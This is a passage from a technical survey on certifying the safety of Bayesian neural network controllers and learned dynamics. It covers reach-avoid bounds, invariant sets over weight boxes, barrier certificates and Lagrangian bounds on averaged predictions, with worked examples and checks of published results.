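The sum of these products over non-overlapping weight boxes is K_k(q). It is a lower bound because it counts each box at its worst outcome and treats weights outside the boxes as failures. If the controller is itself a neural network, the program first bounds the controller's possible actions within the cell.

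Suppose that, for some cell, weight boxes with a total mass of 0.9 send the whole cell into the goal and boxes with mass 0.05 send it back into itself. The remaining 0.05 is uncertified. With one step left, going back to the same cell is worth nothing, so the bound is

0.9 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.9.

With two steps left, a return to the cell leaves one more attempt, which is worth 0.9:

0.9 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.945.

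A third step raises the bound only to 0.947, and further steps cannot raise it above 0.9/0.95 ≈ 0.9474. The gain from the second step depends on redrawing the weights at each step. If the weights are drawn only once, a network that sends the whole cell back into itself does so at every step, and the certified probability stays at 0.9.

The algorithm in both papers is cruder than this sum. It picks one threshold for each cell, the highest value among the neighbouring cells at the next step, and counts only the weight boxes whose worst outcome reaches that threshold. The bound is the threshold times the mass of those boxes. In the example, the threshold is 1 if the goal is close by, so the bound with two steps left is 0.9 instead of 0.945. A threshold of 0.9 would give a weaker bound of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

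Any threshold gives a sound bound, but a high one can reject weight boxes that would have improved the bound. If the neighbouring cells have values of 0.95 and 0.99, and every box of next states touches both, a threshold of 0.99 rejects all the weight boxes. The cell then gets a bound of 0, although 0.95 times the total mass of the weight boxes would have been valid. Wicker and colleagues describe versions with more thresholds, which would reduce this loss.

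### How noise enters

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so no box can contain every possible next state. Wicker and colleagues choose ε so that the noise in each coordinate stays between −ε and ε with probability η. They widen the box of next states by ε on every side and count any larger noise as a failure, so they multiply the bound by ηⁿ, the probability that the noise stays within its limits in all n coordinates.

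They set η to 0.99, which makes ε about 2.58σ. For a state with four coordinates, the factor is 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.961. The bounds in the example become 0.865 with one step left and 0.906 with two, if the wider boxes still land in the same cells.

The factor applies again at every step, which limits the bound. For a four-dimensional state, the bound can't exceed 0.669 if reaching the goal takes ten steps, or 0.134 if it takes 50, however safe the controller is. Raising η to 0.9999 would lift the 50-step limit to 0.98 while widening the margin for noise by only about half, to 3.89σ. An η of 0.99 therefore looks like a poor choice for long runs.

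Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile with this formula. In 2021, the average bound for a hovercraft with five state variables was 0.9706, but the ceiling for any cell outside the goal is 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951. In 2024, the average bound on one four-dimensional task was 0.789 over all states, and 80.8% of states had a bound above zero. The average over those states is therefore 0.976, above the ceiling of 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.961. Goal cells count as 1, but they could raise the average this far only if they made up at least 40% of the certified cells. The experiments may have handled noise differently from the printed formula, for example by leaving out the factor.

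### Using the bound to choose actions

The same recursion can improve the controller. At step k, the program already has K_{k+1} for every cell, so it can try several actions in each cell and keep the one with the highest bound. This is dynamic programming, and it works because the best action now does not depend on how the system reached the cell.

The best action can depend on the time left. Suppose that the example cell has a "cautious" alternative to its current, "direct" action. The cautious action sends the cell into the goal with mass 0.7 and into a neighbouring cell with mass 0.29, and the neighbour has a bound of 0.95 with one step left. Direct is better on the last step (0.9 compared with 0.7), but cautious is better with two steps left, because it gives 0.7 + 0.29 × 0.95 ≈ 0.976, compared with 0.945 for direct.

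This search finds the action that is easiest to certify, which may not be the safest one. An action with a higher true probability of success loses if the bounds for it are looser. Still, the bound holds for whichever action the search selects, so a poor choice can make the controller worse but can't make the certificate wrong. (Both papers print the formula for the best action with the upper end of each range of values where the lower end belongs. Taken literally, it could overstate the bound.)

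In 2024, Wicker and colleagues tested 100 combinations of forces in every cell. To compare them, their pseudocode draws 250 networks from the posterior and averages the lowest value that each network can lead to. This estimate is good enough for choosing an action but not for the certificate.

Trying every action becomes impractical when there are many action variables, so both papers also train neural networks as controllers. The 2021 paper uses gradient ascent to raise the certified bound along with the ordinary reward. The 2024 paper trains a separate network for each time step to steer the predicted next states towards cells with high bounds and away from cells with low ones. Neither method is guaranteed to find the best controller.

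### The 2021 experiments

The 2021 paper tested five simulated agents: a puck sliding on a plane, a simple car, a hovercraft, and two robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator. Each Bayesian neural network had one hidden layer of 64 or 128 units, and a form of variational inference approximated the posterior. The agents collected their own training data while learning the task.

For three of the agents, Wicker and colleagues compared the average certified bound with the success rate in 100 simulated runs from the same starting states. They chose states near the goal. "Before" refers to the controller that the agent first learned, and "after" to the one trained to raise the bound:

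| Task | State variables | Certified before | Simulated before | Certified after | Simulated after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puck, no obstacle | 4 | 0.444 | 0.738 | 0.960 | 0.986 |
| Car, zigzag between triangles | 3 | 0.786 | 1.00 | 0.855 | 1.00 |
| Hovercraft, no obstacle | 5 | 0.668 | 1.00 | 0.971 | 1.00 |

The new controllers cut the gap between the certified and simulated figures from about 0.3 to 0.03 for the puck and the hovercraft. The puck also succeeded more often because its new controller pushed harder in one direction, where the first had pushed too weakly. Most of the gap remained for the car.

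The simulated runs came from the Bayesian neural network itself, so they show how tight the bound is for the model, not how well the model matches the real system. The bounds could be useless farther from the goal. When an obstacle stood between the puck and the goal, states directly behind the obstacle had a bound of 0, although sampled runs got around it safely.

The problems with more than ten dimensions mentioned in the abstract were certified only for a much simpler property. The largest agent, a robot car, has 25 state variables according to the text and 23 in the appendix. Its certificate covers a single step and shows only that the action does not move the car away from the goal. The largest agent with a multi-step certificate was a ball-shaped robot with eight variables. For both robots, Wicker and colleagues did not divide up the variables they considered irrelevant to safety, such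 as the direction of the car's main sensor. They also warn that the models' uncertainty may be poorly calibrated for both robots.

### The 2024 experiments

The 2024 paper concentrated on the puck, which has four state variables and is controlled by two forces. The puck had to get around one obstacle in layout v1, around three in v2, and between five interleaved triangles in the zigzag layout. The model had one hidden layer of 50 units, with a posterior from HMC. The horizon was 50 steps.

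In this table, the first figure in each pair is for the learned controller and the second is for the controller chosen cell by cell from the certified bounds:

| Layout | Average certified bound | States with a bound above zero | Successful simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 0.212 → 0.789 | 63.9% → 80.8% | 78.9% → 94% |
| v2 | 0.192 → 0.597 | 48.4% → 62.4% | 80.5% → 94% |
| Zigzag | 0.189 → 0.710 | 19.3% → 91.0% | 81.5% → 100% |

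In the table, the average bound rose by a factor of 3.1 to 3.8, not the eight to nine stated in the paper's introduction. Some improvement is unsurprising because the search maximises the same bound that the table reports. The rise in successful runs is more informative. Wicker and colleagues explain that the original training only added a penalty for getting close to obstacles, so the puck could still gain by cutting through one. The reach-avoid specification counts any such run as a failure.

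The learned controller's certificates depended strongly on the choice of posterior. On layout v1, its average bound was 0.399 with variational inference and 0.212 with HMC. According to the appendix, the method labelled variational inference was SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights visited during ordinary training. The HMC posterior was five to ten times as uncertain about the dynamics. A narrower posterior is easier to certify, so the higher bound may only reflect overconfidence. After the search for better actions, the two posteriors gave similar bounds, 0.762 and 0.789.

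Small errors in the model build up when each prediction feeds the next. Wicker and colleagues showed this by stopping training early. After 10 or 50 passes through the data, the predicted path was far from the true one within ten steps. After 250 and 1,500 passes, the predicted path was much closer, and the certified bounds also improved. Neither paper adds the model's error to the bound, so a high certified probability does not by itself show that the real puck would reach the goal.

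They also varied the depth of the network, with 12 units in each layer. The average bound was 0.811 with one layer, 0.763 with two and 0.621 with three. Drawing more weight vectors raised the three-layer figure to 0.867 and took only 1.5 times as long. Much of the drop at three layers therefore came from drawing too few weight vectors. The paper gives no bounds with more weight vectors for the shallower networks, so the remaining effect of depth is unclear.

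### How the cost grows with the number of state variables

If the grid divides each of n state variables into m intervals, it has mⁿ cells. The algorithm has to process almost all of them at each of the N steps, which takes about N·mⁿ calculations, each with many weight boxes. Testing t values for each of c action variables multiplies the number of calculations by t^c.

Smaller cells give better bounds, as splitting T does for a single prediction, but halving the cell width in four dimensions multiplies the number of cells by 16.

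For the four-dimensional puck, training the model and the first controller took about 10 minutes. Certification took 6 hours and the search for better actions took 8 hours, on 90 logical processor cores. For layouts v1 and v2, the appendix lists a grid of 30,625 cells (35 × 35 × 5 × 5). Letting the puck move in a third direction would add one position and one velocity, which would multiply the number of cells by 175 (35 × 5). At the same speed per cell, certification would take about 44 days.

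Wicker and colleagues tested higher-dimensional versions of the puck by certifying one step at a time towards a nearby goal that moves with the puck. They still obtained a bound of about 0.5 with 48 dimensions, and they certified networks with up to 1,000 hidden units in a 12-dimensional version. This suggests that checking a single cell scales fairly well with the number of variables, and that the number of cells limits multi-step certificates. One-step bounds are also weaker evidence than multi-step ones. If each of 50 steps succeeds with probability at least 0.99, the guaranteed probability that the whole run succeeds is only 0.605, and even that guarantee requires a bound for every state the system can reach along the way.

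### Related work on learned dynamics

Several later methods certify learned dynamics with other kinds of model. In *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022) used a network with fixed weights and random noise. For each cell and action, they computed lower and upper limits on the probability of moving to every other cell. These limits define an interval Markov decision process, and they looked for the controller that performs best under the worst-case probabilities within the limits. The method handles richer tasks than reach-avoid, such as visiting several places in order. They certified networks with up to five hidden layers and hundreds of units in each, much larger than the Bayesian models above. However, because the weights are fixed, the model no longer represents uncertainty about the dynamics.

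*Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) accounts for that uncertainty again, but with a different method. It learns the dynamics with deep kernel learning, which combines a neural network with a Gaussian process, and widens the probability bounds to allow for the model's error as well as for noise and the size of the cells. If the error bounds are correct, its guarantee therefore applies to the unknown system itself, whereas the reach-avoid bounds of 2021 and 2024 apply only to the model.

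*Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2022) avoids the backward recursion by finding a barrier function, a function of the state that is small at the start and large in unsafe states. If its expected value can grow only slowly from step to step, the system is unlikely to become unsafe, and the function gives a lower bound on the probability of staying safe. This work also uses fixed weights. Methods based on barrier functions can still scale poorly with dimension. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a recent one that learns barrier functions for unknown systems but samples the states on a grid, which again needs many more points as the number of variables grows.

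Adams, Figueiredo and Laurenti (2025), in *Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise*, work forwards from a set of possible distributions over the initial state. At each step, they compute a set that is certain to contain the true distribution. Each set consists of all distributions within some distance of a mixture of Gaussians. The method also allows for uncertainty about the noise distribution, whereas Wicker and colleagues assume it is a known Gaussian.

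*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) studies networks with neither noise nor random weights. It trains controllers that are provably safe for a limited number of steps, with fixed or moving obstacles. Training gradually increases the number of steps to verify, and different starting states can have different controllers. The paper acknowledges that this guarantee is weaker than a proof that the system never leaves a safe set.

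## 2021: Bayesian controllers that must stay safe indefinitely

In the work of Wicker and colleagues on learned dynamics, the model of the system was random and the controller was not. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, studied the reverse case. The dynamics f are known, and the controller is a Bayesian neural network that draws new weights at every step:

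x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), where u_t = π_w(x_t) and w is a fresh draw from q(w)

The network π_w, with weights w, chooses the action u_t. A user specifies a set of start states and a set of unsafe states, and no run from a start state may ever reach an unsafe one. Random controllers are useful in reinforcement learning, where an agent has to try different actions to find out which ones work.

### Why a high P_safe is not enough

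As with learned dynamics, redrawing the weights at every step weakens a guarantee that rests only on a certified set of weights. If the set has posterior mass 0.99, the chance that 500 draws all land in it is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. The true probability of a safe run can be much higher, since draws outside the set may be harmless, but the certificate does not establish this.

Redrawing can also cause failures even when every network is safe on its own. Suppose the state is a pair of numbers (a, b), network A moves it to (2b, 0), and network B moves it to (0, 2a). Both numbers start between −1 and 1, and a state is unsafe if either number reaches 3 or −3. With either network alone, both numbers stay between −2 and 2, and the state is (0, 0) after two steps. But if A acts first and B second, the state goes from (1, 1) to (2, 0) and then to (0, 4), which is unsafe. If both networks are equally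 likely, P_safe for the whole run is 1 with a single draw, while a controller that redraws at each step fails half the time from (1, 1).

Gaussian weights add a further problem because they are unbounded. Lechner and colleagues therefore call Bayesian neural networks "unsafe by default". In one of their test systems, the controller can change a state variable by at most 0.2 per step, and the variable has to stay between −1.2 and 1.2. Twelve steps of the maximum size in the same direction break this limit from any safe state. A Gaussian posterior gives such a sequence a small but positive probability, so in an endless run it eventually happens with probability one, and no verifier can certify a positive probability of staying safe forever.

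### Safe boxes and invariant sets

Lechner and colleagues restrict the controller to a weight box W, centred on the posterior mean, and prove that every sequence of draws from W is safe. The proof uses a positive invariant, which is a set I of states with three properties:

- I contains every start state.
- I contains no unsafe state.
- From any state in I, every network in W leads to another state in I.

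A run therefore starts in I and can never leave it. The third property concerns a single step, but it covers every sequence of draws, including one draw kept for the whole run. Once the proof is complete, the controller rejects any draw outside W and draws again.

For example, suppose a system has one state variable, x, which grows by 20% per step without control. The controller adds −wx + b, so the next state is (1.2 − w)x + b. The weight w has mean 0.7, the bias b has mean 0, and both have a standard deviation of 0.1. Runs start with x between −1 and 1, and x is unsafe if it reaches 2 or −2.

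With a half-width of two standard deviations, the factor 1.2 − w is at most 0.7 and b is at most 0.2. From any start state, x is therefore within 0.9 of zero after one step, so the interval from −1 to 1 is an invariant. With three standard deviations, x can leave that interval by reaching 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, but the interval from −1.5 to 1.5 is an invariant because 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.3 = 1.5. With four, no safe invariant exists, since repeated worst-case draws push x past 2. The largest half-width that still allows a safe invariant is about 3.3 standard deviations.

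The box with a half-width of three standard deviations has mass 0.995, but the chance that 500 draws all fall inside it is only 6.7%. Rejecting the draws that fall outside, about one in 185, makes the controller safe indefinitely.

### Learning the invariant

A formula gives the invariant in this example, but for a neural controller with several state variables its shape is unknown. Lechner and colleagues train a second network g, with fixed weights, and define I as the set of states where g(x) is zero or more. The procedure is a loop:

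1. Label some start states as inside I and some unsafe states as outside. Optionally, add random states and label each one according to whether a simulated run from it reaches an unsafe state.
2. Train g on these labels.
3. Search for a violation of any of the three properties.
4. If the search finds one, add it to the training data and return to step 2. If it proves that there is none, the weight box is safe.

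A violation of the third property is a pair of states, x inside I and its successor x′ outside I. The learner can repair it by shrinking I to exclude x or growing I to include x′. The loss for the pair is the product of the two errors, so correcting either one is enough.

The simulated labels can be wrong, because a simulation covers only some draws and a limited number of steps. Wrong labels can slow the search, but they cannot produce a false certificate, since step 3 does not rely on them. If time runs out, the pseudocode returns "Unsafe", which only means the loop found no invariant. Lechner and colleagues leave proofs that a weight box is unsafe to future work.

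To find a large box, they start with a small half-width and increase it until the proof fails or time runs out. Each attempt starts from the network g and the labelled states of the last successful attempt.

### An exact encoding of interval weights

The search in step 3 has to be exhaustive, so Lechner and colleagues use mixed-integer linear programming. Take a ReLU unit with input s and output z, where s lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. A variable a, which is either 0 or 1, records whether the unit is active:

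z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ u·a, z ≤ s − l·(1 − a)

If a is 1, these constraints force z to equal s, and if a is 0, they force z to be zero.

The difficulty with a weight box is the product of an unknown weight and an unknown z, which Batten and colleagues gave as the reason why such solvers do not apply directly. Lechner and colleagues avoid the product by removing the weights from the problem. Let M_ij be the mean of a weight, m_i the mean of a bias and ε the half-width of the box in the weights' own units. The outputs z_j of ReLU units are never negative, so the input of unit i in the next layer satisfies

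Σ_j (M_ij − ε) z_j + m_i − ε ≤ s_i ≤ Σ_j (M_ij + ε) z_j + m_i + ε.

All the coefficients are known numbers, so both constraints are linear. Conversely, every value of s_i between these limits results from some choice of weights in the box. Each weight feeds only one unit, so the choices for different units never conflict, and the encoding is therefore exact.

In the example with two hidden units from the section on interval and linear bounds, these constraints give the true minimum output of 1. Interval bounds gave 0.16 and linear bounds gave 0.88.

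It also follows that searching a weight box for a violation is no harder, in the worst case, than searching a single ReLU network. This is hard to reconcile with Wurm's result, described in the first section, that varying the weights makes the search as hard as solving systems of polynomial equations. Wurm's result probably depends on another condition, such as running the same unknown weights on several inputs.

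The first layer needs separate treatment because its inputs, the state variables, can be negative. Multiplying an input of −2 by a weight between 1 and 1.2 gives a value between −2.4 and −2, so the larger weight gives the lower limit instead of the upper one. The encoding therefore splits each input into a positive and a negative part, each with its own coefficients.

The dynamics also have to be piecewise linear, because solvers for nonlinear constraints handle only smaller problems. Checking the third property takes one copy of the controller and two copies of g, one for x and one for x′. For the pendulum described below, these copies contain 40 ReLU units in total, with up to 2^40 combinations of active and inactive units.

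### Three small test systems

All the controllers had one hidden layer of 16 units. For each system, Lechner and colleagues trained one controller with random weights only in the output layer and one with random weights in both layers.

The first system is linear and has two state variables. Both start between −0.6 and 0.6 and must stay between −1.2 and 1.2. The second is an inverted pendulum, with a piecewise linear function in place of the sine. It starts within 30 degrees of upright, and it fails if it tilts by 0.9 radians (about 52 degrees) or swings too fast. In the third, an agent moves up or down to avoid an approaching intruder.

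The table gives the largest half-width proved safe (in standard deviations) and the run time. "Basic labels" means the initial labels covered only start and unsafe states.

| System and random layers | No retraining on counterexamples | Retraining, basic labels | Retraining, simulated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, output layer | none (3 s) | 1.5 (569 s) | 2 (760 s) |
| Linear, both layers | 0.2 (3 s) | 0.5 (6 s) | 0.5 (96 s) |
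| Pendulum, output layer | none (2 s) | 2 (220 s) | 2 (40 s) |
| Pendulum, both layers | none (2 s) | 0.2 (1,729 s) | 1.5 (877 s) |
| Collision avoidance, output layer | none (2 s) | none | 2 (154 s) |
| Collision avoidance, both layers | none (2 s) | none | 1.5 (225 s) |

Retraining on counterexamples helped most, because the first candidate invariant failed in five of six cases. Collision avoidance also needed the simulated labels.

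Collision avoidance barely tests indefinite safety. The intruder starts five units away and comes one unit closer at every step, so the encounter is over after five steps. (The appendix also gives five as the distance at which a collision happens, which would make some start states unsafe. The intended distance is presumably zero.)

These networks are tiny, yet the search took up to 29 minutes. According to the code's notes, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), free solvers can handle only the linear system, and the other systems need a commercial one. A controller that works from camera images would be far beyond what this method can handle.

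### What rejection does to the posterior

Even with a half-width of 1.5 or 2 standard deviations, the mass of a box shrinks with every additional weight. Zeng, Yang and colleagues calculated the masses of the 2021 boxes in *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Systems with Bayesian Neural Network Controllers* (2023). With random weights only in the output layer, the masses were 0.45 for the linear system and the pendulum and 0.09 for collision avoidance. With both layers random, they were 9 × 10⁻⁷ for the pendulum, 7 × 10⁻¹¹ for collision avoidance and 3.6 × 10⁻⁴¹ for the linear system.

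The three masses imply 97 random weights for the first two systems and 163 for collision avoidance, but the networks described in the 2021 paper have 65 and 115. The weight counts match if the positive and negative parts of each state variable are separate inputs. With the smaller networks, the masses would still be only about 9 × 10⁻⁵, 7 × 10⁻⁸ and 8 × 10⁻²⁸.

A controller that redraws until its weights fall in the box needs about two attempts on average when the box has a probability mass of 0.45, and more than a million when the mass is 9 × 10⁻⁷. If the weights are independent Gaussians, the program can easily avoid this by drawing each weight separately from a Gaussian truncated to its interval, which wastes few draws.

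The change to the posterior is harder to avoid. Restricting the distribution can change the probability of an event by as much as 1 minus the mass of the box. This maximum change is 0.55 in the best cases and almost 1 for the controllers with two random layers. The restriction also reduces each weight's standard deviation, to 88% of the original value with a cut-off at two standard deviations, 74% at 1.5 and 28% at 0.5.

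If only the output layer is random, the standard deviation of the network's output falls by the same factor in every state. The controller remains more uncertain in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones, but any fixed alarm threshold, like those for the simulated car in 2019, would need adjusting. With two random layers, the effect can differ from state to state. One could also estimate uncertainty from the full posterior and use the box only to choose actions.

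Lechner and colleagues describe rejection as a way to "re-calibrate" the network, but they measured only half-widths and run times, not whether the restricted network's uncertainty matches its errors or how well it performs its task. Restricting an exact posterior to the box gives the same result as starting from a prior that rules out all weights outside it. But they choose the box after training, to make the controller safe, so the objection to the robust likelihood applies here too.

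The controllers in these experiments may have had little learned uncertainty to lose. According to the notes for the code, the random weights had a standard deviation of 0.1 in controllers with one random layer and 0.05 in those with two. Using the same standard deviation for every random weight in a controller suggests that someone set it by hand.

### Larger safe sets

Zeng and colleagues analyze the system and the network separately. They first fit a polynomial p(x) to the controller at the posterior mean, then look for the largest margin γ such that the system stays safe whenever the action is within γ of p(x). They prove this with a barrier certificate, a function that is at least zero at the start states, negative at the unsafe states and increasing wherever it equals zero, so no run from a start state can reach an unsafe one. Finally, they draw weight boxes as in the 2020 algorithm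 and keep those in which every network's output stays within γ of p(x).

This method handles continuous time and polynomial dynamics directly. It can also combine many boxes, because every network in them keeps its actions within the same range. Boxes with separate invariants could not be combined this way, as networks A and B show.

For the linear system with two random layers, the half-width of the certified box around the mean rose from 0.5 to 2.3 standard deviations, and the box's probability mass rose from 3.6 × 10⁻⁴¹ to 0.12. On six nonlinear systems with up to seven state variables, the boxes around the mean had masses between 0.54 and 0.84. The controllers again had a single hidden layer of 16 units. Zeng and colleagues say that dividing up the state space makes the method slow.

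They also report total masses of 0.82 to 0.99 for each controller's boxes. These totals may be unreliable because the step that removes overlaps follows the 2020 method, whose code contained an error. For the linear system with two random layers, the reported total is 0.90. If all 5,000 sampled boxes had a half-width of 2.3, their masses would add up to only about 0.12 on average, even before correcting for overlap. Either the sampled boxes were much wider than that, or the total is too high.

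### Learning inside a safe box

Lechner and colleagues also sketched, but did not test, a use for safe boxes during training. The agent explores with weights from the box, and after each update the program moves the mean weights back into the box if they have left it. The network with the new mean weights is then safe, but the program has to certify a new box around them before the agent explores again.

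Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) developed a similar idea in *SafeAdapt* for controllers with deterministic weights. They credit research on Bayesian neural networks with introducing certified regions of weights. The user labels every action that could lead to an unsafe state in the next step. SafeAdapt then uses interval bounds to certify a box of weights in which the network's preferred action is always safe. When the agent learns a new task, SafeAdapt clips each update to this box. In two small grid worlds, the agents adapted to the new task and provably remained safe on the old one. A standard method that only penalises changes to important weights did not preserve safety. The guarantee covers only the preferred action, so it does not extend to random exploration.

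Alternating between training and checking also limits how large the systems can be. Lechner and colleagues suggested building the check into the training. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) does this for barrier certificates, using a loss function that covers whole sets of states at once.

### Random controllers in random systems

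The guarantees for random controllers from Lechner and colleagues and from Zeng and colleagues assume known dynamics without random disturbances. In the talk *Closed-loop Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks and Stochastic Control Systems*, Lechner (2022) listed combining a random controller with a random system as future work. Restricting the weights is not enough in that case if the disturbances are Gaussian, because a large enough disturbance can push the state out of any bounded set, so no bounded invariant exists.

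*Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) instead bounds the probability of staying safe forever. It uses a barrier function like the one in the previous section, except that its expected value never increases, so the bound has no time limit. If the function is never negative, at most 0.01 at the start and at least 1 in every unsafe state, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 0.01. Such a function could in principle cover random weights and random disturbances together. It cannot give a useful bound where failure is certain in the long run, as in the linear system with unrestricted Gaussian weights, so the controller there would still have to reject some of the weights it draws.

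## 2021: Bounding averaged predictions with Lagrange multipliers

A classifier that averages many networks can be safe even if some of those networks are not. The certificates for robustly trained posteriors covered such an average only for a fixed list of sampled networks. In *Verifying Probabilistic Specifications with Functional Lagrangians*, Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021) bounded the exact average over a continuous distribution of weights, for networks with no special training. The NeurIPS version is called *Make Sure You're Unsure* because one use of the method is to prove that a Bayesian neural network gives no class a high probability on unfamiliar inputs.

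### Multipliers for a fixed network

The method builds on Lagrange multipliers, a classical tool for optimisation with constraints. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, applied them to networks with fixed weights. They treat the values in each layer as separate unknowns, so the equations that link one layer to the next become constraints. For a network with one hidden layer, let s = h(x) be the inputs of the hidden units, and let F(s) be the output that should stay low. The task is to

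maximise F(s) over x in T and s in B, subject to s = h(x),

where B is a box that contains every value s can take. Interval or linear bounds supply this box.

The next step drops the constraint and puts a price on breaking it. A multiplier θ_i is the price per unit of mismatch in s_i:

max over x in T and s in B of F(s) + θ·(h(x) − s)

If s equals h(x), the extra term is zero. Every output that the network can really produce is therefore still among the candidates, and the new maximum can't be below the true one, whatever θ is. This property is called weak duality. The new problem is also easier because it splits into two parts:

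max over x of θ·h(x), plus max over s of F(s) − θ·s.

A gradient method then adjusts θ to lower the bound. One can stop it at any time and still have a valid bound.

Suppose two hidden units both receive x, which lies between −1 and 1, so their inputs s₁ and s₂ both equal x. The output is ReLU(s₁) − ReLU(s₂), which is always zero. With both multipliers at zero, the bound is 1, the same as with IBP. With multipliers of ½ and −½, the terms in x cancel and the remaining terms simplify to ½|s₁| − ½|s₂|, so the bound falls to 0.5.

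No other multipliers give a tighter bound in this example. In general, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) shows that this kind of dual cannot give a tighter bound than the best convex relaxation that treats each layer separately.

### From prices to functions

Berrada and colleagues replace the linear penalty with λ(h(x)) − λ(s), where λ can be any function. This penalty is also zero when s equals h(x), so weak duality still holds. In the example, choosing λ(s) = ReLU(s₁) − ReLU(s₂) gives the exact answer of zero.

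When the weights are random, the input x determines only the distribution of s, and the constraint requires this distribution to be the one the first layer produces from x. This gives a separate equation for every possible value of s. Each equation needs its own multiplier, so the multipliers together form a function λ(s).

For a Bayesian neural network with one hidden layer, let y be the class scores and c(y) the quantity to average, such as the softmax probability of one class. There are two links, from x to s and from s to y, so the method uses two functions, λ₁(s) and λ₂(y). For any draw of the weights,

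c(y) = λ₁(s) + [λ₂(y) − λ₁(s)] + [c(y) − λ₂(y)],

because everything added is also subtracted. Now average both sides over the weights for a fixed x. The weights of different layers are independent, so the average of λ₂(y) for a given s does not depend on x. No average can exceed the largest value of the thing averaged, so E[c(y) | x] is at most the sum of

1. the maximum of E[λ₁(s) | x] over x in T,
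2. the maximum of E[λ₂(y) | s] − λ₁(s) over the possible values of s,
3. the maximum of c(y) − λ₂(y) over the possible values of y.

Berrada and colleagues reach the same bound through the constraints on distributions. Each further hidden layer adds one more problem like the second.

The bound is exact if λ₂(y) = c(y) and λ₁(s) = E[c(y) | s]. The second and third maxima are then zero, and the first is the original problem, so the calculation is no easier. But this choice shows that the limit on tightness for linear multipliers does not apply to a rich enough class of functions.

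A small example shows how much the choice matters. Let x lie between 0 and 1, let s = ux with u uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and let the output be ReLU(s). The average output is x/4, so its true maximum is 0.25. One function λ(s) is enough here:

| λ(s) | Bound on the average output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| s/2 | 0.5 |
| s/2 + 0.433s² | 0.289 |
| ReLU(s) | 0.25 |

The first row is what a check of the whole weight box would give, since it assumes the worst weight.

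### Functions that work in practice

With linear functions, the averages in the first two problems depend only on the mean weights, so each hidden layer gives the same problem as it would in a fixed network at the posterior mean. For a ReLU unit with input z between l and u, to maximise a·ReLU(z) − b·z for known a and b, the program only has to check z at l, at u and, if it lies between them, at zero. The spread of the posterior affects the bound only through the limits l and u and the limits on the scores.

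The last problem is harder because c(y) involves softmax. Berrada and colleagues solve it exactly by considering three cases for each score: at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between. Ten classes give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, each of which leads to a polynomial equation in one unknown. The time does not depend on the network's size, but a hundred classes would take too long. While searching for good multipliers, the program uses gradient ascent instead, which can miss the maximum, so it runs the exact method once at the end to get a valid certificate.

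Quadratic functions also account for variances, but the problems for the hidden layers are no longer easy to solve. Berrada and colleagues show that, for fixed networks, quadratic functions reproduce an existing method based on semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices.

They use an exponential term for a different task, in which the weights are fixed and the input is random. An image μ receives independent zero-mean noise in each pixel, with tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The first function is

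λ₁(s) = α·s + exp(γ·s + κ).

If the first layer computes s = Wx + b, and m = Wμ + b is the mean of s, the average of λ₁(s) is at most

α·m + exp(γ·m + κ + ½σ²‖Wᵀγ‖²).

The printed formula omits μ's contribution to γ·m. The second problem subtracts λ₁(s), so its exponential term penalises extreme hidden values. The exponential adds little to the average, because independent noise rarely pushes many pixels in the same harmful direction. A convex program gives an upper bound for the second problem.

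The exponential term also has a closed-form average for Gaussian weights and for dropout. However, all the experiments with random weights used linear functions.

### Clipped posteriors

Linear functions fail if the hidden values are unbounded. Suppose u in the example is Gaussian, so s can be any number. Then ReLU(s) − θs has no maximum for any θ, because it grows without limit as s increases if θ is below 1, and as s decreases if θ is above 0.

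The linear functions used in the experiments require finite limits at every layer, which Berrada and colleagues list as a limitation of their approach. Weak duality itself does not require bounded weights. For example, if u is standard normal, λ(s) = s/2 + s²/4 gives a bound of 0.5, compared with a true value of about 0.40.

They therefore clip each weight's Gaussian posterior at three standard deviations from its mean. This restricts the posterior to a single weight box with λ = 3, as Lechner and colleagues did for controllers. The certificate is sound for the clipped distribution, so the full guarantee holds for a system that draws its weights from that distribution.

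The guarantee does not carry over to the original posterior. Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023) calculated in *BNN-DP*, whose method avoids clipping, that the box holds only 0.1% of the posterior for a network with two hidden layers of 48 units. The digit network with two layers of 128 units has about 118,000 weights, so its box holds about 10⁻¹³⁹ of the posterior. A typical draw from that network's original posterior has about 320 weights outside their intervals.

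If the box has mass m and the clipped average of a class probability is at most p, the full average is at most

m·p + (1 − m),

because the weights outside the box could give a probability of 1. With m near zero, this formula gives no useful limit. Clipping the same network at five standard deviations would make m about 0.93, and a certified limit of 0.60 would rise only to 0.63. The limits on each layer would be wider, however, so p itself might be higher.

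Clipping at three standard deviations probably changes the predictions very little in practice, because each weight keeps its mean and 98.7% of its standard deviation. However, this does not prove that the predictions will be similar.

The certificate covers the exact average, but a real system averages a finite number of draws. By the 2019 sampling formula, 738 draws keep a class probability within 0.05 of the exact average with 95% confidence. This applies to one input chosen before the draws. An attacker who knows the sampled networks could look for an input where the error is larger.

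### Robustness of digit classifiers

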